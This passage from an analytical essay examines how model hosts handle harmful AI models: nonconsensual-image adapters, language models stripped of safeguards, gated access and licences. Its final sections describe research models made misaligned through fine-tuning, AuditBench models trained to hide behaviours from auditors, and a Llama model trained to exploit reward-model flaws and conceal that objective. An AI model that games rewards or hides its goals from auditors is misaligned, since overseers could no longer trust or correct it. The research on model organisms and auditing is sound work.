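A model card can therefore show that a model breaks a host's rules, but it can't establish that the model complies. A host hardly needs to test a model whose card advertises that it undresses people, but it learns very little from a bland card. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes models that users had copied to Hugging Face after Civitai deleted them, under generic names that didn't indicate whom they depicted. Hugging Face's terms forbid misleading content, so a false description is itself a reason for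 removal, but someone has to discover that it is false.

GitHub's wider list of evidence helps here because people who distribute an abusive tool usually want others to find it and have to explain somewhere what it does, perhaps on a linked website or in replies to users. A moderator who follows those links may learn more than from an hour of prompting the model. This method fails when the distributors advertise the model in a private chat group that its page doesn't link to.

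### Xi Jinping and Joe Biden sing

One host removed voice models that made a synthetic Xi Jinping sing, while similar models of Joe Biden stayed online. Presumably neither leader had agreed to be imitated, which raises the question of whether the host applied its rules consistently.

This result is difficult to derive from any of the written rules. If Hugging Face's concern for consent covers politicians, both sets should be removed. Civitai's ban on real people would also exclude both, if it applied to voices. GitHub would probably keep both. Its *Misinformation and Disinformation* policy bars manipulated media likely to mislead people in a way that harms the public interest, but generally allows parody and takes account of clear disclaimers. Audio of a president singing is unlikely to deceive many people, regardless of the president's country.

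The difference could have legitimate reasons. Hosts act largely on complaints, and perhaps nobody complained about Biden. One set might have been clearly labeled and the other not, or people might have used one set for something more harmful than songs. A government may also have applied pressure. Gorwa and Veale observe that outside parties already ask hosts to remove particular models. One pair of cases is not enough to show political bias, but when a host doesn't explain its decisions, an outsider who knows only the two outcomes cannot tell a neutral decision from a concession to Beijing.

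On ModelScope, Alibaba's Chinese counterpart to Hugging Face, an uploader could predict the same unequal treatment. Chinese law requires platforms to stop the spread of prohibited content, including political content, when they discover it, so Alibaba would have a strong reason to remove a mocking imitation of Xi and a much weaker one to remove an imitation of Biden.

### Models that the rules do not name

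Neither model organisms, which are made harmful for research, nor scientific models tuned towards toxins or viruses fit any of these categories well. GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies* do not mention either kind, and Hugging Face's policy does not appear to either.

A complainant would have to rely on a rule written for another purpose. GitHub bans false or intentionally deceptive information that is likely to harm the public interest, including people's health. The doctoral student's chatbot, trained to give reckless financial advice, will produce a lot of bad information, but the student isn't deceiving anyone if they disclose this on the model card. GitHub's protection for dual-use research would fit the case better, but it covers only vulnerabilities, malware and exploits. For the biology model, the nearest prohibition is the one on unlawful content, which applies only where a law already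 forbids publishing the model.

Both hosts could still remove either model. GitHub keeps "full discretion" over how it responds to violations and says it will resolve disputes in favour of protecting users as a whole, and Hugging Face can act on a concern alone. But the student can't look up in advance whether the chatbot is acceptable, and a moderator has no standard for deciding when a biology model is too dangerous to host. The moderator would also find the danger harder to recognise than the harm in a fake nude of a classmate, because it takes a specialist to judge whether a molecule or a genetic sequence is hazardous.

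## What happens when hosts enforce their rules, and when they do not

Researchers have measured how hosts treat image generators much more often than how they treat model organisms or biology models. The largest study so far, Wang, Xu and Lin's *Monet* (2026), covers 23,947 image models whose makers advertise them for something that at least one major host prohibits or restricts.

### 23,947 image models on eight hosts

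Wang and colleagues searched seven model hosts (Civitai, Hugging Face, ModelScope, LiblibAI, SeaArt, Shakker and TensorArt) and CivArchive, which indexes models from other hosts and publishes no content policy. They drew 99 search terms from the seven hosts' written policies and retrieved 42,906 full models and adapters. They then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to classify each model by its title, tags, description and sample images. GPT-5 classified 28,948 as text-to-image models, and 23,947 of these as advertising a restricted service. About 95% of those 23,947 are adapters.

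We can't tell from this how common such models are on the hosts, because the researchers searched for words like "weapon" and "nudify". They call their total of 23,947 a lower bound because some makers hide what a model is for. But they count each version of a model, and each copy on another host, as a separate model, so the collection contains fewer distinct models than that. Two experts checked a sample of 500 and found that about 88% of GPT-5's labels were right. In one error, GPT-5 read a maker's warning against political manipulation as an offer to help with it.

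The definition of harm matters more than these errors. Wang and colleagues combined the rules of all seven hosts, so a model counts as harmful if any host restricts what it offers, even if the host that stores it does not. Of the 23,947 models, 76% involve sexual content and 38% involve intellectual property infringement, with some in both groups. The largest subcategory, sexualised poses and camera angles, has 17,499 models. Only three of the seven hosts restrict it, and Civitai and Hugging Face do not. The study also found 1,105 models that advertise minors in sexual contexts, 935 that imitate real people and one for hate or extremism. Most of the models counted as harmful are therefore for pornography or fan art, and many of them break no rule on the site that stores them.

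The researchers also tested whether the models work as advertised. They ran 170 of them and 18 of the general models they were built on, and had another AI system score the images for harmfulness from 1 to 5. On requests that matched their advertised purpose, the specialised models averaged 3.42, or 3.49 with the trigger words their makers recommend. The general models averaged 3.07. That is a fairly small marginal risk, although an average over 17 subcategories could hide a large difference in one of them. For example, a general model can already draw gore, but it usually needs an adapter to draw a particular private person from a text prompt.

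### How many models survive a ban

Wang and colleagues report that 9,760 of the models (40.76%) are mirrors, which one host copied or listed from another. But 8,318 of these are on CivArchive, where every entry is a mirror by design. On the other seven hosts, only about 9% of the models are labeled as coming from elsewhere.

The study also found that 997 of the 8,318 models on CivArchive (11.99%) remained accessible after Civitai, their original platform, had removed them. These 997 make up about 4% of the whole collection. The study does not give the total number of models Civitai had removed, so we cannot work out how often a banned model stays available. If Civitai had removed 1,200 such models, its bans would have achieved very little, but if it had removed 20,000, most of them would have disappeared from the places the researchers searched.

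CivArchive mostly links to files on other hosts, and Hugging Face is its main store for archived copies. The researchers traced 2,099 CivArchive entries to 3,820 files on Hugging Face, uploaded by only 424 accounts. About 80% of the repositories holding these files had an empty model card or none. Hugging Face relies heavily on visitors to report bad models, and a visitor has little reason to report a file with no description.

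### Payment processors and the ban on real people

Civitai, which stores more of the models in the study than any other host, changed its rules twice in 2025. It banned content involving incest and similar themes, and later content involving real people. 404 Media attributed both changes to pressure from the companies that process card payments, which a site that charges its users can hardly operate without.

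Civitai made the first change on 23 April 2025. The next day, CivArchive gained a large number of entries copied from Civitai. Of the models in the Monet study that date from that month, 62% are on CivArchive, and 79% of those arrived on 24 April. Wang and colleagues suggest that the new policy influenced where developers chose to publish. A few archivists copying in bulk would explain the one-day spike at least as well, especially since so few accounts uploaded the archived files on Hugging Face. In April, Civitai gained 451 new models of the kinds the study counts, and in May it gained 446, so the new rules hardly slowed its uploads. Many of those models presumably still complied with the rules.

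Before the ban on models of real people, *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) had identified almost 35,000 downloadable deepfake models, most of them on Civitai, with nearly 15 million downloads since late 2022. After the ban, 404 Media found that users had uploaded over 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face. That is about one in seven if the two counts are roughly comparable, which suggests that the ban reduced the supply. The evidence is rough, because the counts used different methods and other models may have reappeared on sites that nobody checked.

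Hugging Face's rules already prohibited sexual content made without consent when Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the site hosted models for making sexual images of teenage celebrities. After Transformer sent the company the models' URLs, Hugging Face removed some of the models but left up others that Transformer had also reported.

Civitai wrote the ban, but according to 404 Media, which had been documenting the abuse for some time, the company acted because of its payment processors. The processors could threaten Civitai's income without a court order or a finding about any particular model. This worked quickly, which helped the people in the pictures, but it also produced a blunt rule. A processor cares about the kind of business it serves and has no reason to distinguish a fake nude from Indiana Jones fan art. An uploader who loses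 a harmless model can complain to Civitai but cannot appeal to the card company.

The processors' decision also applied only to Civitai. They probably have less influence over Hugging Face, which stores public models for free and has had investors such as Google, Amazon and Nvidia. When the same files were uploaded there, it was up to Hugging Face's staff to act, and for thousands of models they either decided to do nothing or never looked.

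### What visitors asked for in the browser

People who want a fake nude may not need a specialised model. In their July 2026 audit for AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin tested the nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and asked it in plain words, without trying to trick it, to make the person topless. Seven of the nine complied. The models were popular general-purpose image editors, so most of them probably fall outside the definition of a deliberately harmful model.

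For a second test, Bouchaud and Semenzin collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each, and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. They wanted to know whether the authors had added any moderation. The third test was their week of logging requests on Spaces of their own, where visitors received an error message in place of a picture. The percentages from the three tests are shares of different things:

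| Finding | Result | Share of |
|---|---|---|
| Models that undressed the person | 7 of 9 | Models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces |
| Spaces that checked their output | 3% | Nearly 500 popular Spaces |
| Spaces that checked prompts or input pictures | None | The same Spaces |
| Sexual requests | 73%, about 790 | 1,081 distinct requests |
| Requests to undress or sexualise the person in the picture | 83%, about 655 | Sexual requests |
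| Women among the people targeted | 95% | People in those 655 or so requests |
| Requests that targeted a minor | 6.7%, about 53 | Sexual requests |
| Requests about recognisable people | 3.6%, about 39 | All 1,081 requests |

The figure of nearly 500 Spaces comes from a letter that Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Hugging Face as the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026).

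The second test supports only the claim that creators of popular Spaces almost never add moderation. The sample was not random, and a language model can misread code. The test also excluded private and gated Spaces. A Space without a filter can still be harmless if its model refuses harmful requests, but the first test suggests that most models do not.

Even the few Spaces with a filter may have a poor one. They typically use the Safety Checker that comes with Stable Diffusion, a family of open image generators. Wang and colleagues tested this filter on six of their models with 34 harmful prompts each, and it flagged only 17% of the attempts. That figure understates how well it works against fake nudes, because the filter is designed to detect explicit sexual images and many of the prompts asked for other things. The best of the four alternatives they tested flagged 96%, but they report no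 test on harmless prompts, so we don't know how often it would block an ordinary picture.

The audit's 73% figure is hard to interpret. To protect visitors' privacy, Bouchaud and Semenzin recorded no accounts or addresses, so 1,081 requests could have come from a thousand people or from fifty. Someone who got an error message might also have reworded the request and tried again, and each new wording would count as another request. Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound for such Spaces because they had not advertised theirs as sexual. This is doubtful, because people whom other services have refused have more reason to try every new Space than people who want to remove a background, who already have plenty of good tools. The percentage could therefore be lower on a well-known Space.

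The researchers also had a model classify the requests, checked only a subset by hand, and could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people. But even if the true share of sexual requests were half as large, strangers would still have sent hundreds of them in a week to Spaces that nobody had promoted. About 53 requests targeted minors, and the audit of other people's Spaces found almost no filters that would have stopped such requests.

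### Whether Hugging Face could test its Spaces

According to Hassan's letter, Hugging Face had told the press that it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. The company acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards of some image-editing tools and said it was working on this. Others defended the company by arguing that Spaces run whatever code their creators write. This makes a universal filter difficult to build, since one Space may take a photograph and a sentence while another takes a sound file or slider settings.

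AI Forensics responded in August with a prototype that tests Spaces from the outside, which Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) describe in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*. It checks whether a Space can turn a picture of a clothed person into a sexual image of the same person. One program looks for sexual content in the result, and another compares the two faces, because a sexual image of no particular person is not NCII. The test can run automatically on most Spaces because programs can send requests to almost any app built with Gradio, a common toolkit for making demos, and 83% of the 55 image-editing Spaces trending at the time used it.

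Bouchaud and Faddoul ran the system on Hugging Face and report finding "multiple" Spaces able to undress people, but they give no exact number or error rates. They concede that the cut-off for a matching face is arbitrary and that a nudity detector misses degrading pictures of clothed people. The system also can't detect a Space that makes fakes of celebrities without an input photograph. They consider this a small gap, since 96% of the NCII requests in their experiment concerned people who were not public figures.

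Hugging Face was talking about filtering every request, whereas the prototype tests each Space from time to time, so it does not refute what the company said. But occasional testing would be enough to enforce the existing policy against the worst Spaces, and it would cost far less. Hugging Face could start with the popular ones, ask their authors to add a filter, and switch off any Space whose author refused. It would have to repeat the tests, because an author can change a Space after it passes. Since Hugging Face runs the Spaces on its own machines, it is much better placed to do this than a small research group.

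The host would then face a harder decision about general editing models. If seven of the nine leading models fail the test, strict enforcement would shut down a large part of an ordinary, mostly legitimate category. Requiring a filter in the Space while leaving the weights available seems a reasonable compromise. It would stop casual users in the browser and let researchers and artists keep the model.

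Hassan wrote to Hugging Face on 30 July, two days after the audit appeared, and asked for answers by 20 August. She asked what review a Space gets before it goes public, how many Spaces the company had found that could make NCII, and how many it had removed. She also asked whether it had ever tried to filter prompts or outputs, what had prevented it from doing so, and how people depicted in NCII can notify the company. A senator's letter does not compel a company to reply, but she asked for the right numbers, because outsiders can count the Spaces still online but only Hugging Face knows how many it has removed.

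France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the audit's findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content online (Loupia, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, 2026). The EU's ban on systems for making sexual deepfakes has applied since 2 December, according to Euronews (*UE : l’interdiction des IA de deepfakes sexuels entre en vigueur*, 2026).

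### Language models without safeguards

Hugging Face's enforcement is at least as hard to predict for text. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. This count misses untagged models and includes any that are wrongly tagged.

An earlier study, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), examined 8,608 repositories of modified models and tested 20 of the models on unsafe requests. The modified models complied with about 80% of the requests on average, compared with about 19% for unmodified models. The 2026 count was lower than the number in this study, but the two used different methods, so the difference does not mean that such models became rarer.

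A model's danger depends on its capability as well as its compliance, because a weak model that answers every question may still give useless answers. The open-weight models of 2026 are much more capable. Stokel-Walker cites tests that Anthropic published in September on GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safeguards complied with every harmful request.

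In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. Other models from the same uploader stayed online, including another version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards, which visitors can download after accepting some conditions. Models that other people advertised for attacks also stayed up. The makers of one claimed that it had written working ransomware in their tests. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

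Hugging Face's ban on models that write malicious code may not cover a model that refuses nothing, so the company could defend leaving thousands of them up. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that the process "turns a model into an answering machine" and nothing more. These models also have legitimate users, such as security testers, whose requests ordinary models sometimes refuse. But this defence doesn't cover models advertised for attacks. If the company was applying its policy in the October takedown, it should have removed those as well, unless it accepted them as tools for authorised testing, in which case it should say so.

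Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he thinks offering the finished model to everyone creates a further risk. Kurenkov had made much the same argument about GPT-4chan. It is stronger here because the finished model is useful for more than producing insults. But the argument applies mainly to people with little skill, some of whom will lack the hardware to run a large model.

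### Whether a takedown helps when copies remain

None of these studies measured how many people used a model before and after its removal, including those who used copies, which would be the best evidence. In the Monet study, Wang and colleagues report an average of 23,023 downloads for models on CivArchive and 1,549 for models on Civitai. That gap may overstate how much people use models after a ban. CivArchive mostly lists files that other sites store, so its figures may include downloads from the original hosts, some of them from before a ban. A few very popular models, including one with 19 million downloads, also raise the average.

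A takedown probably still reduces a model's use. Most people find models by searching a large host or following a link from someone else, and a takedown removes the model from the search results and breaks the link. The copies that 404 Media found on Hugging Face had generic names, so searching there for an actress's name would not have turned them up. An outside index such as CivArchive helps people find copies, but presumably far fewer people know about it than use Civitai. A takedown also removes the sample pictures and comments that made the model attractive, and the maker learns that work on another upload may be wasted.

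Other companies can undo part of this effect by running the models for their customers, who then don't need a powerful computer or have to download a file. Two such companies offered 3,930 of the models that Wang and colleagues identified, including 1,517 found through CivArchive. The researchers don't report how many of the 1,517 had been banned elsewhere, but a host that bans a model clearly can't stop these companies from offering it.

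How much a takedown achieves also depends on whether people have a substitute. Removing one language model without safeguards does very little if thousands of similar ones remain on the same site, even if nobody kept a copy. Removing an adapter trained on one woman's face used to achieve more, because the alternative was skilled work in Photoshop. Now anyone with a photograph of her can try a general image-editing model. Hosts should still remove the adapter, since it exists only to imitate her and its page may show sexual pictures of her. But for most people in her position, filters on the popular Spaces would probably prevent more abuse than removing adapters.

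Wang and colleagues recommend that hosts share digital fingerprints of the models they remove, so that other hosts can recognise the same file under a different name. This would have worked for the 5,000 models that moved from Civitai to Hugging Face, provided that people had copied the files unchanged. Sharing fingerprints would not settle disagreements about what to ban, as Hugging Face has no reason to delete fan art just because Civitai did. The hosts could limit sharing to NCII and CSAM, which both hosts already prohibit. Hugging Face could also start without an agreement by reviewing the 424 accounts that uploaded the archived files.

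## What gated access checks

A takedown doesn't remove the copies people already have, so some model makers try to control who can download their models. With gated access, users must identify themselves, accept terms or wait for approval before they can download a model. How much protection this gives depends on whether anyone checks what users write. On Hugging Face, the person who uploaded the model is responsible for checking.

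### How a gate works on Hugging Face

Suppose the doctoral student who trained a chatbot to give reckless financial advice wants to share it only with other researchers. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, new models have no gate, so the student has to switch one on in the model's settings. Hugging Face may also ask an uploader to do this when users flag a model as high-risk. In the case of GPT-4chan, Hugging Face switched on the gate itself.

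Approval is automatic unless the student changes the setting. Anyone with a Hugging Face account who agrees to share their username and email address gets the model files immediately. The student can add checkboxes and questions about the applicant's country, employer or intended use, but under automatic approval no answer leads to a refusal.

If the student chooses manual approval, Hugging Face emails them about new requests, and they accept or reject each applicant. They can see the applicant's username, full name, email address and answers. They might look up the applicant's publications or write to a university address, but they aren't required to. The student doesn't have to give a reason for rejecting someone, and a rejected applicant cannot apply again unless the student resets the request.

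Hugging Face runs the form and releases the files only to approved accounts. Its documentation describes no review of applicants by its own staff and sets no standard for whom an author should approve. A participant in the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com* wrote that the company "does not intervene in principle". Hugging Face does offer a location check, which lets authors whose licences exclude the European Union block users whose internet addresses place them there.

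The maker of a harmful model therefore decides who may have it. That is reasonable for the student, who wants to keep the model among researchers, but it gives no protection when the maker of an undressing model controls access, since he could admit his friends and reject a journalist.

The student can withdraw an approval at any time, but this only blocks further downloads.

### From a tick box to a locked server

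Gates differ in how much anyone verifies and in who would notice misuse later. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Gate | What someone checks | Misusers it stops | Cost to honest researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through licence | Nothing | Businesses and people who keep to contracts | Seconds, or a lawyer's time |
| Form with automatic approval | Nothing, but the author has a record | People who won't leave a name and don't think to invent one | A minute and some privacy |
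| Approval by the author | Whether the answers sound plausible | People who are careless or open about bad aims | Days of waiting, and sometimes an unexplained refusal |
| Verified affiliation | Whether an institution or referee knows the applicant | Outsiders with invented identities | Weeks of waiting, and exclusion for many independent researchers |
| Signed agreement with an institution | Whether an official will accept responsibility | Insiders who fear for their jobs | Legal negotiation, and exclusion for anyone without an institution |
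| Access only through a server | What approved users ask the model to do | Approved users who turn to misuse, once the operator notices | No chance to inspect or alter the weights |

A competent liar can get past a licence, a form and most authors. Verifying affiliations makes lying much harder, but it would also exclude people without an institution, such as Kilcher and many hobbyists who do useful safety work.

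Authors can make Hugging Face's gate much stricter than its default. One dataset's owner requires a link to a verified certificate from a research ethics course, copying the process for hospital records described below.

Owners can also set different access requirements for different versions of the same material. Bridge2AI-Voice is a collection of voice recordings linked to health information. Researchers can get measurements derived from the recordings through the medical data repository PhysioNet, but they need their institution's sign-off to get the raw audio, according to PhysioNet's *2026 News* (2026). The student could similarly publish a large sample of the chatbot's answers, which is all most readers of the paper would need, and reserve the weights for approved applicants.

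### Credentialed access to hospital records

Oakden-Rayner proposed MIMIC, a family of hospital databases, as a template for GPT-4chan. MIMIC is also on PhysioNet, which a laboratory at MIT runs. Applicants first take a free online course on research with human data and submit the full completion report. According to MIMIC's access guide, they also describe their research, state their affiliation and, if they are students or postdocs, name a supervisor as a reference.

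According to PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?*, its staff then make two independent checks. They review the applicant's identity and whether the applicant has a legitimate interest in the data, and they may email the reference and wait for a reply. They also verify the training, and can do so directly with the course provider. Once approved, the researcher signs a separate agreement for each MIMIC database and can then download the files.

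Under PhysioNet's agreement, the researcher personally promises not to try to identify patients, not to share access with anyone, to keep the data secure and to use it only for lawful scientific research. Either side can end the agreement, but the researcher's obligations continue. Nobody signs for the university, so if the researcher breaks the agreement, PhysioNet has a contract only with that person and not with their employer.

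Most applicants have a career to lose, so the process should deter carelessness and casual sharing. It would do much less to deter a determined leaker, especially one who expected nobody to trace the copy.

Checking applicants takes a lot of work. ORCID (2022), an organisation that issues identifiers to researchers, reported that PhysioNet's staff typically reviewed about 350 applications a week. At that pace, reviewing the roughly 1,400 people who downloaded GPT-4chan in its first days would have taken a month, although many of them would presumably never have applied. Approval normally takes one or two weeks, but in April 2022 PhysioNet (2022) warned of delays of up to 45 days. In June 2026 it again warned of significant delays, this time because of staffing changes.

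Some honest researchers cannot get access at all. Since July 2025, PhysioNet has blocked certain datasets for people who connect from, or have affiliations in, China, Russia, Iran and three other countries. PhysioNet's *2025 News* (2025) attributes the block to a US Justice Department rule on sensitive data and adds that it is not a judgment on these researchers' work.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four general language models, and offered the weights to researchers it approved case by case. In early March, someone posted a link on 4chan to download them by torrent, which lets people copy files directly from one another's computers. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described LLaMA as the most powerful language model then available to the public.

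The leak probably came from an approved recipient. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaked files contained the leaker's unique identifier, which Meta had included to trace leaks. In its statement to CyberScoop, Meta did not confirm this and said only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process".

Meta then sent GitHub a copyright notice in March 2023 about material that helped people download the model (Meta, 2023). GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in a network of copies, but this could not remove the weights from the computers of people sharing the torrent.

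In June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered keeping the model on its own servers and giving researchers access there.

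Each additional recipient raises the chance of a leak. If each of *n* recipients independently leaks with probability *p*, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If vetting is so good that only one recipient in a thousand would leak, that chance is about 5% with 50 recipients and about 63% with 1,000. A gate might therefore work quite well for a model organism that a few dozen laboratories want to study, but it is much less likely to work for a model that thousands of people want.

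Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the leak had left LLaMA "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it. People who respected Meta's terms still had to apply for access, while others could download the torrent. Three months later, the misuse that the senators could cite was fairly mild, such as automated conversations on the dating app Tinder. The leak is much better evidence that gated access fails than that its failure caused serious harm, though a similar leak of a hazardous model could be far more damaging.

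### Licences that forbid certain uses

Some makers attach a behavioural-use licence, which lets people use a model for anything except a list of forbidden purposes. The best-known are the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which Hugging Face promotes and the makers of the language model BLOOM adopted. These licences typically require anyone who shares the model, or a modified version of it, to apply the same restrictions.

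Enforcing a licence is mainly up to whoever granted it. They would have to discover the misuse, identify who was responsible, show that the output came from this particular model and pay for a lawsuit, possibly in another country. The law is also unsettled on whether copyright protects weights, so they may have to rely on contract law instead. Someone harmed by the model is not a party to the licence and usually cannot enforce it.

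Even a rich company may struggle to enforce its licence. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited. The paper concludes that governments should worry more about who can get the weights than about what the licence permits.

A model maker who intends abuse won't enforce a licence against his own users. The base model's licence is more useful, because the company that granted it may object to what he has made. That company could ask a host to remove a fine-tuned version that breaks the licence, without waiting for a victim to complain. Licences also influence established businesses, whose lawyers read them.

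### Trusted access to models on a company's servers

Companies that never release the weights can vet users and supervise them afterwards. OpenAI does this for cybersecurity and biology, where the same abilities can help both defenders and attackers. Approved users get models that refuse fewer requests, or specialised models that other customers cannot use.

OpenAI's gated access programme for cybersecurity is called Daybreak. Individuals must pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a paid plan and a physical security key for logging in, under OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. They can apply only for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, which covers work such as analysing malware and checking software patches.

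The higher tier, Daybreak Red, is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test security. OpenAI may ask applicants about their security expertise, the work they plan and the workspace they will use. It requires separate approval for its specialised GPT-6 Cyber model and accepts requests to that model only from approved internet addresses. Members may not resell their access or build it into products for their customers, and paying OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval.

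For biology, OpenAI vets the organisation more closely. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The institution must have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person who oversees access. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. OpenAI further restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model. At launch in April 2026, OpenAI offered the model only to selected enterprise customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

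These checks resemble PhysioNet's, with more attention to the employer, and they can fail in the same way. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that they are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". But after approving a customer, it can still refuse individual requests, look for suspicious patterns in the traffic through its servers, and suspend the customer. It can also set different conditions for each model. For example, Daybreak Blue members get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but need Red approval to get the same from the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

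None of this would work if the weights were public, because anyone could run the model without showing ID, and suspending an account wouldn't stop them. The security keys protect approved accounts from thieves, who could otherwise use the model until OpenAI noticed. A thief who copied the weights could use the model indefinitely.

This security limits what researchers can do. Those who study model organisms usually need to examine or retrain the weights, which they can't do through a server that only answers questions. They also depend on the company to keep a model available. OpenAI plans to remove an earlier cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, from its programming interface in February 2027, and outsiders will then be unable to repeat experiments that relied on it there. The company alone also decides whom to suspend.

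The doctoral student could run the chatbot on a rented server and keep the weights private, but somebody would have to pay for the server, and the student would have to read the logs. Hugging Face's most expensive hardware would cost about $17,000 a month if it ran continuously, though a small chatbot could run on much cheaper hardware.

### How often anyone is refused

No one appears to have published data on how often applications for gated access are refused, or how often authors check what applicants write. PhysioNet's figure of 350 applications a week does not include a refusal rate, and OpenAI says only that approval "is not automatic".

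The available evidence consists of complaints. In August 2026 hallowheart, a researcher at the Harbin Institute of Technology, asked Meta to reopen a rejected application for SAM 3, a model that picks out objects in images (*Request for reconsideration of gated model access*). An independent researcher, landrock0720, made a similar plea in *Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access*. The person who started the Llama 3.3 thread had got the model through Meta's own website but was refused on Hugging Face. So model authors do refuse people who seem to have ordinary purposes, and one company can both accept and refuse the same applicant. The complaints can't be used to tell whether authors also admit people they should refuse, because people who lie to get access have no reason to complain.

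Hugging Face already holds data that could partly show how authors screen applicants. For each request, it records the outcome, when the applicant asked and when the author decided. It could publish the share of gated models that use manual approval and the share of applicants their authors reject. The times would also help, since an approval two seconds after the request probably came from a script. Researchers could test whether authors verify the answers by sending applications that name invented employers and counting how many succeed.

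## Harmful models that researchers publish on purpose

Some safety researchers publish their deliberately harmful models without restricting who can download them. These models are called model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists use to study disease. Researchers who give a model a hidden goal know what an audit of it should find. If a company audits an ordinary chatbot and finds no hidden goal, it can't be sure whether there was none or the audit missed it.

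Publishing the weights lets outsiders repeat an experiment or try a new detection method on the same model. It also lets them compare methods fairly, which is why Anthropic released AuditBench, a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess it. Anthropic found that an AI agent with an auditing tool may underuse it or fail to draw the right conclusion from its results.

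### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of insecure code. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including encouragement to self-harm, sexist remarks and claims that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment" because narrow training had produced broadly bad behaviour.

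The effect was particularly strong in GPT-4o, but OpenAI does not release that model's weights, so the team could publish only its open-weight models. In April 2025 the team's Hugging Face page listed one, Qwen-Coder-Insecure, last updated on 25 February. The listing showed no access restrictions.

Before publishing, Betley and colleagues surveyed experts about the results, not about whether the weights were safe to release. The answers showed that the effect was highly unexpected. That is a good reason to tell other researchers about the finding, but it has little bearing on the safety of the release.

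Qwen-Coder-Insecure was awkward to study because it has 32 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time and was incoherent 33% of the time. Ed Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues therefore made cleaner model organisms, announced in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. The financial version is very similar to the chatbot the doctoral student has in mind.

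The 32-billion-parameter models trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers between 18% and 39% of the time, and fewer than 1% of their answers were incoherent. GPT-4o graded their answers to eight open-ended questions, counting an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The team found the effect in all nine models it tried, the smallest of which had 0.5 billion parameters and would run on an ordinary laptop. It also produced the effect with a tiny adapter that changes one part of one layer, which gives researchers far less to search for the cause.

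Turner and colleagues put all their code, data and fine-tuned models on GitHub and Hugging Face. In their announcement, they don't discuss misuse or name anyone who reviewed the release. They had support from a research training programme and a grant from Open Philanthropy. Either organisation could have set conditions, but Turner and colleagues mention none.

In the comments, one reader thought it "terribly unwise" to leave the training data online as plain text, where programs that collect text for future AI models might pick it up. Another suggested encrypting the data and putting the password in the project's instructions. The team replied that harm was unlikely but the fix was easy, and password-protected the data, though not the model's weights. A later reader who could not find the password was told it was in the instructions. The password is meant to stop automatic collection, and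 anyone who wants the data can still get it.

As with GPT-4chan, the closest thing to an outside review was a public thread after the release. It went better this time because the commenters asked for something specific and easy to do, and the researchers agreed.

### A model with a hidden objective

Anthropic trained one of its own models to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Outsiders could read about the exercise but not examine the model. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, because they thought auditing research would benefit from more public examples.

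The objective was to get high scores from a reward model, a program that rates a chatbot's answers during training. The team first trained Llama on invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate, even when it didn't suit the dish. The team then trained Llama to prefer answers that exploited these flaws, and finally to hide what it was doing.

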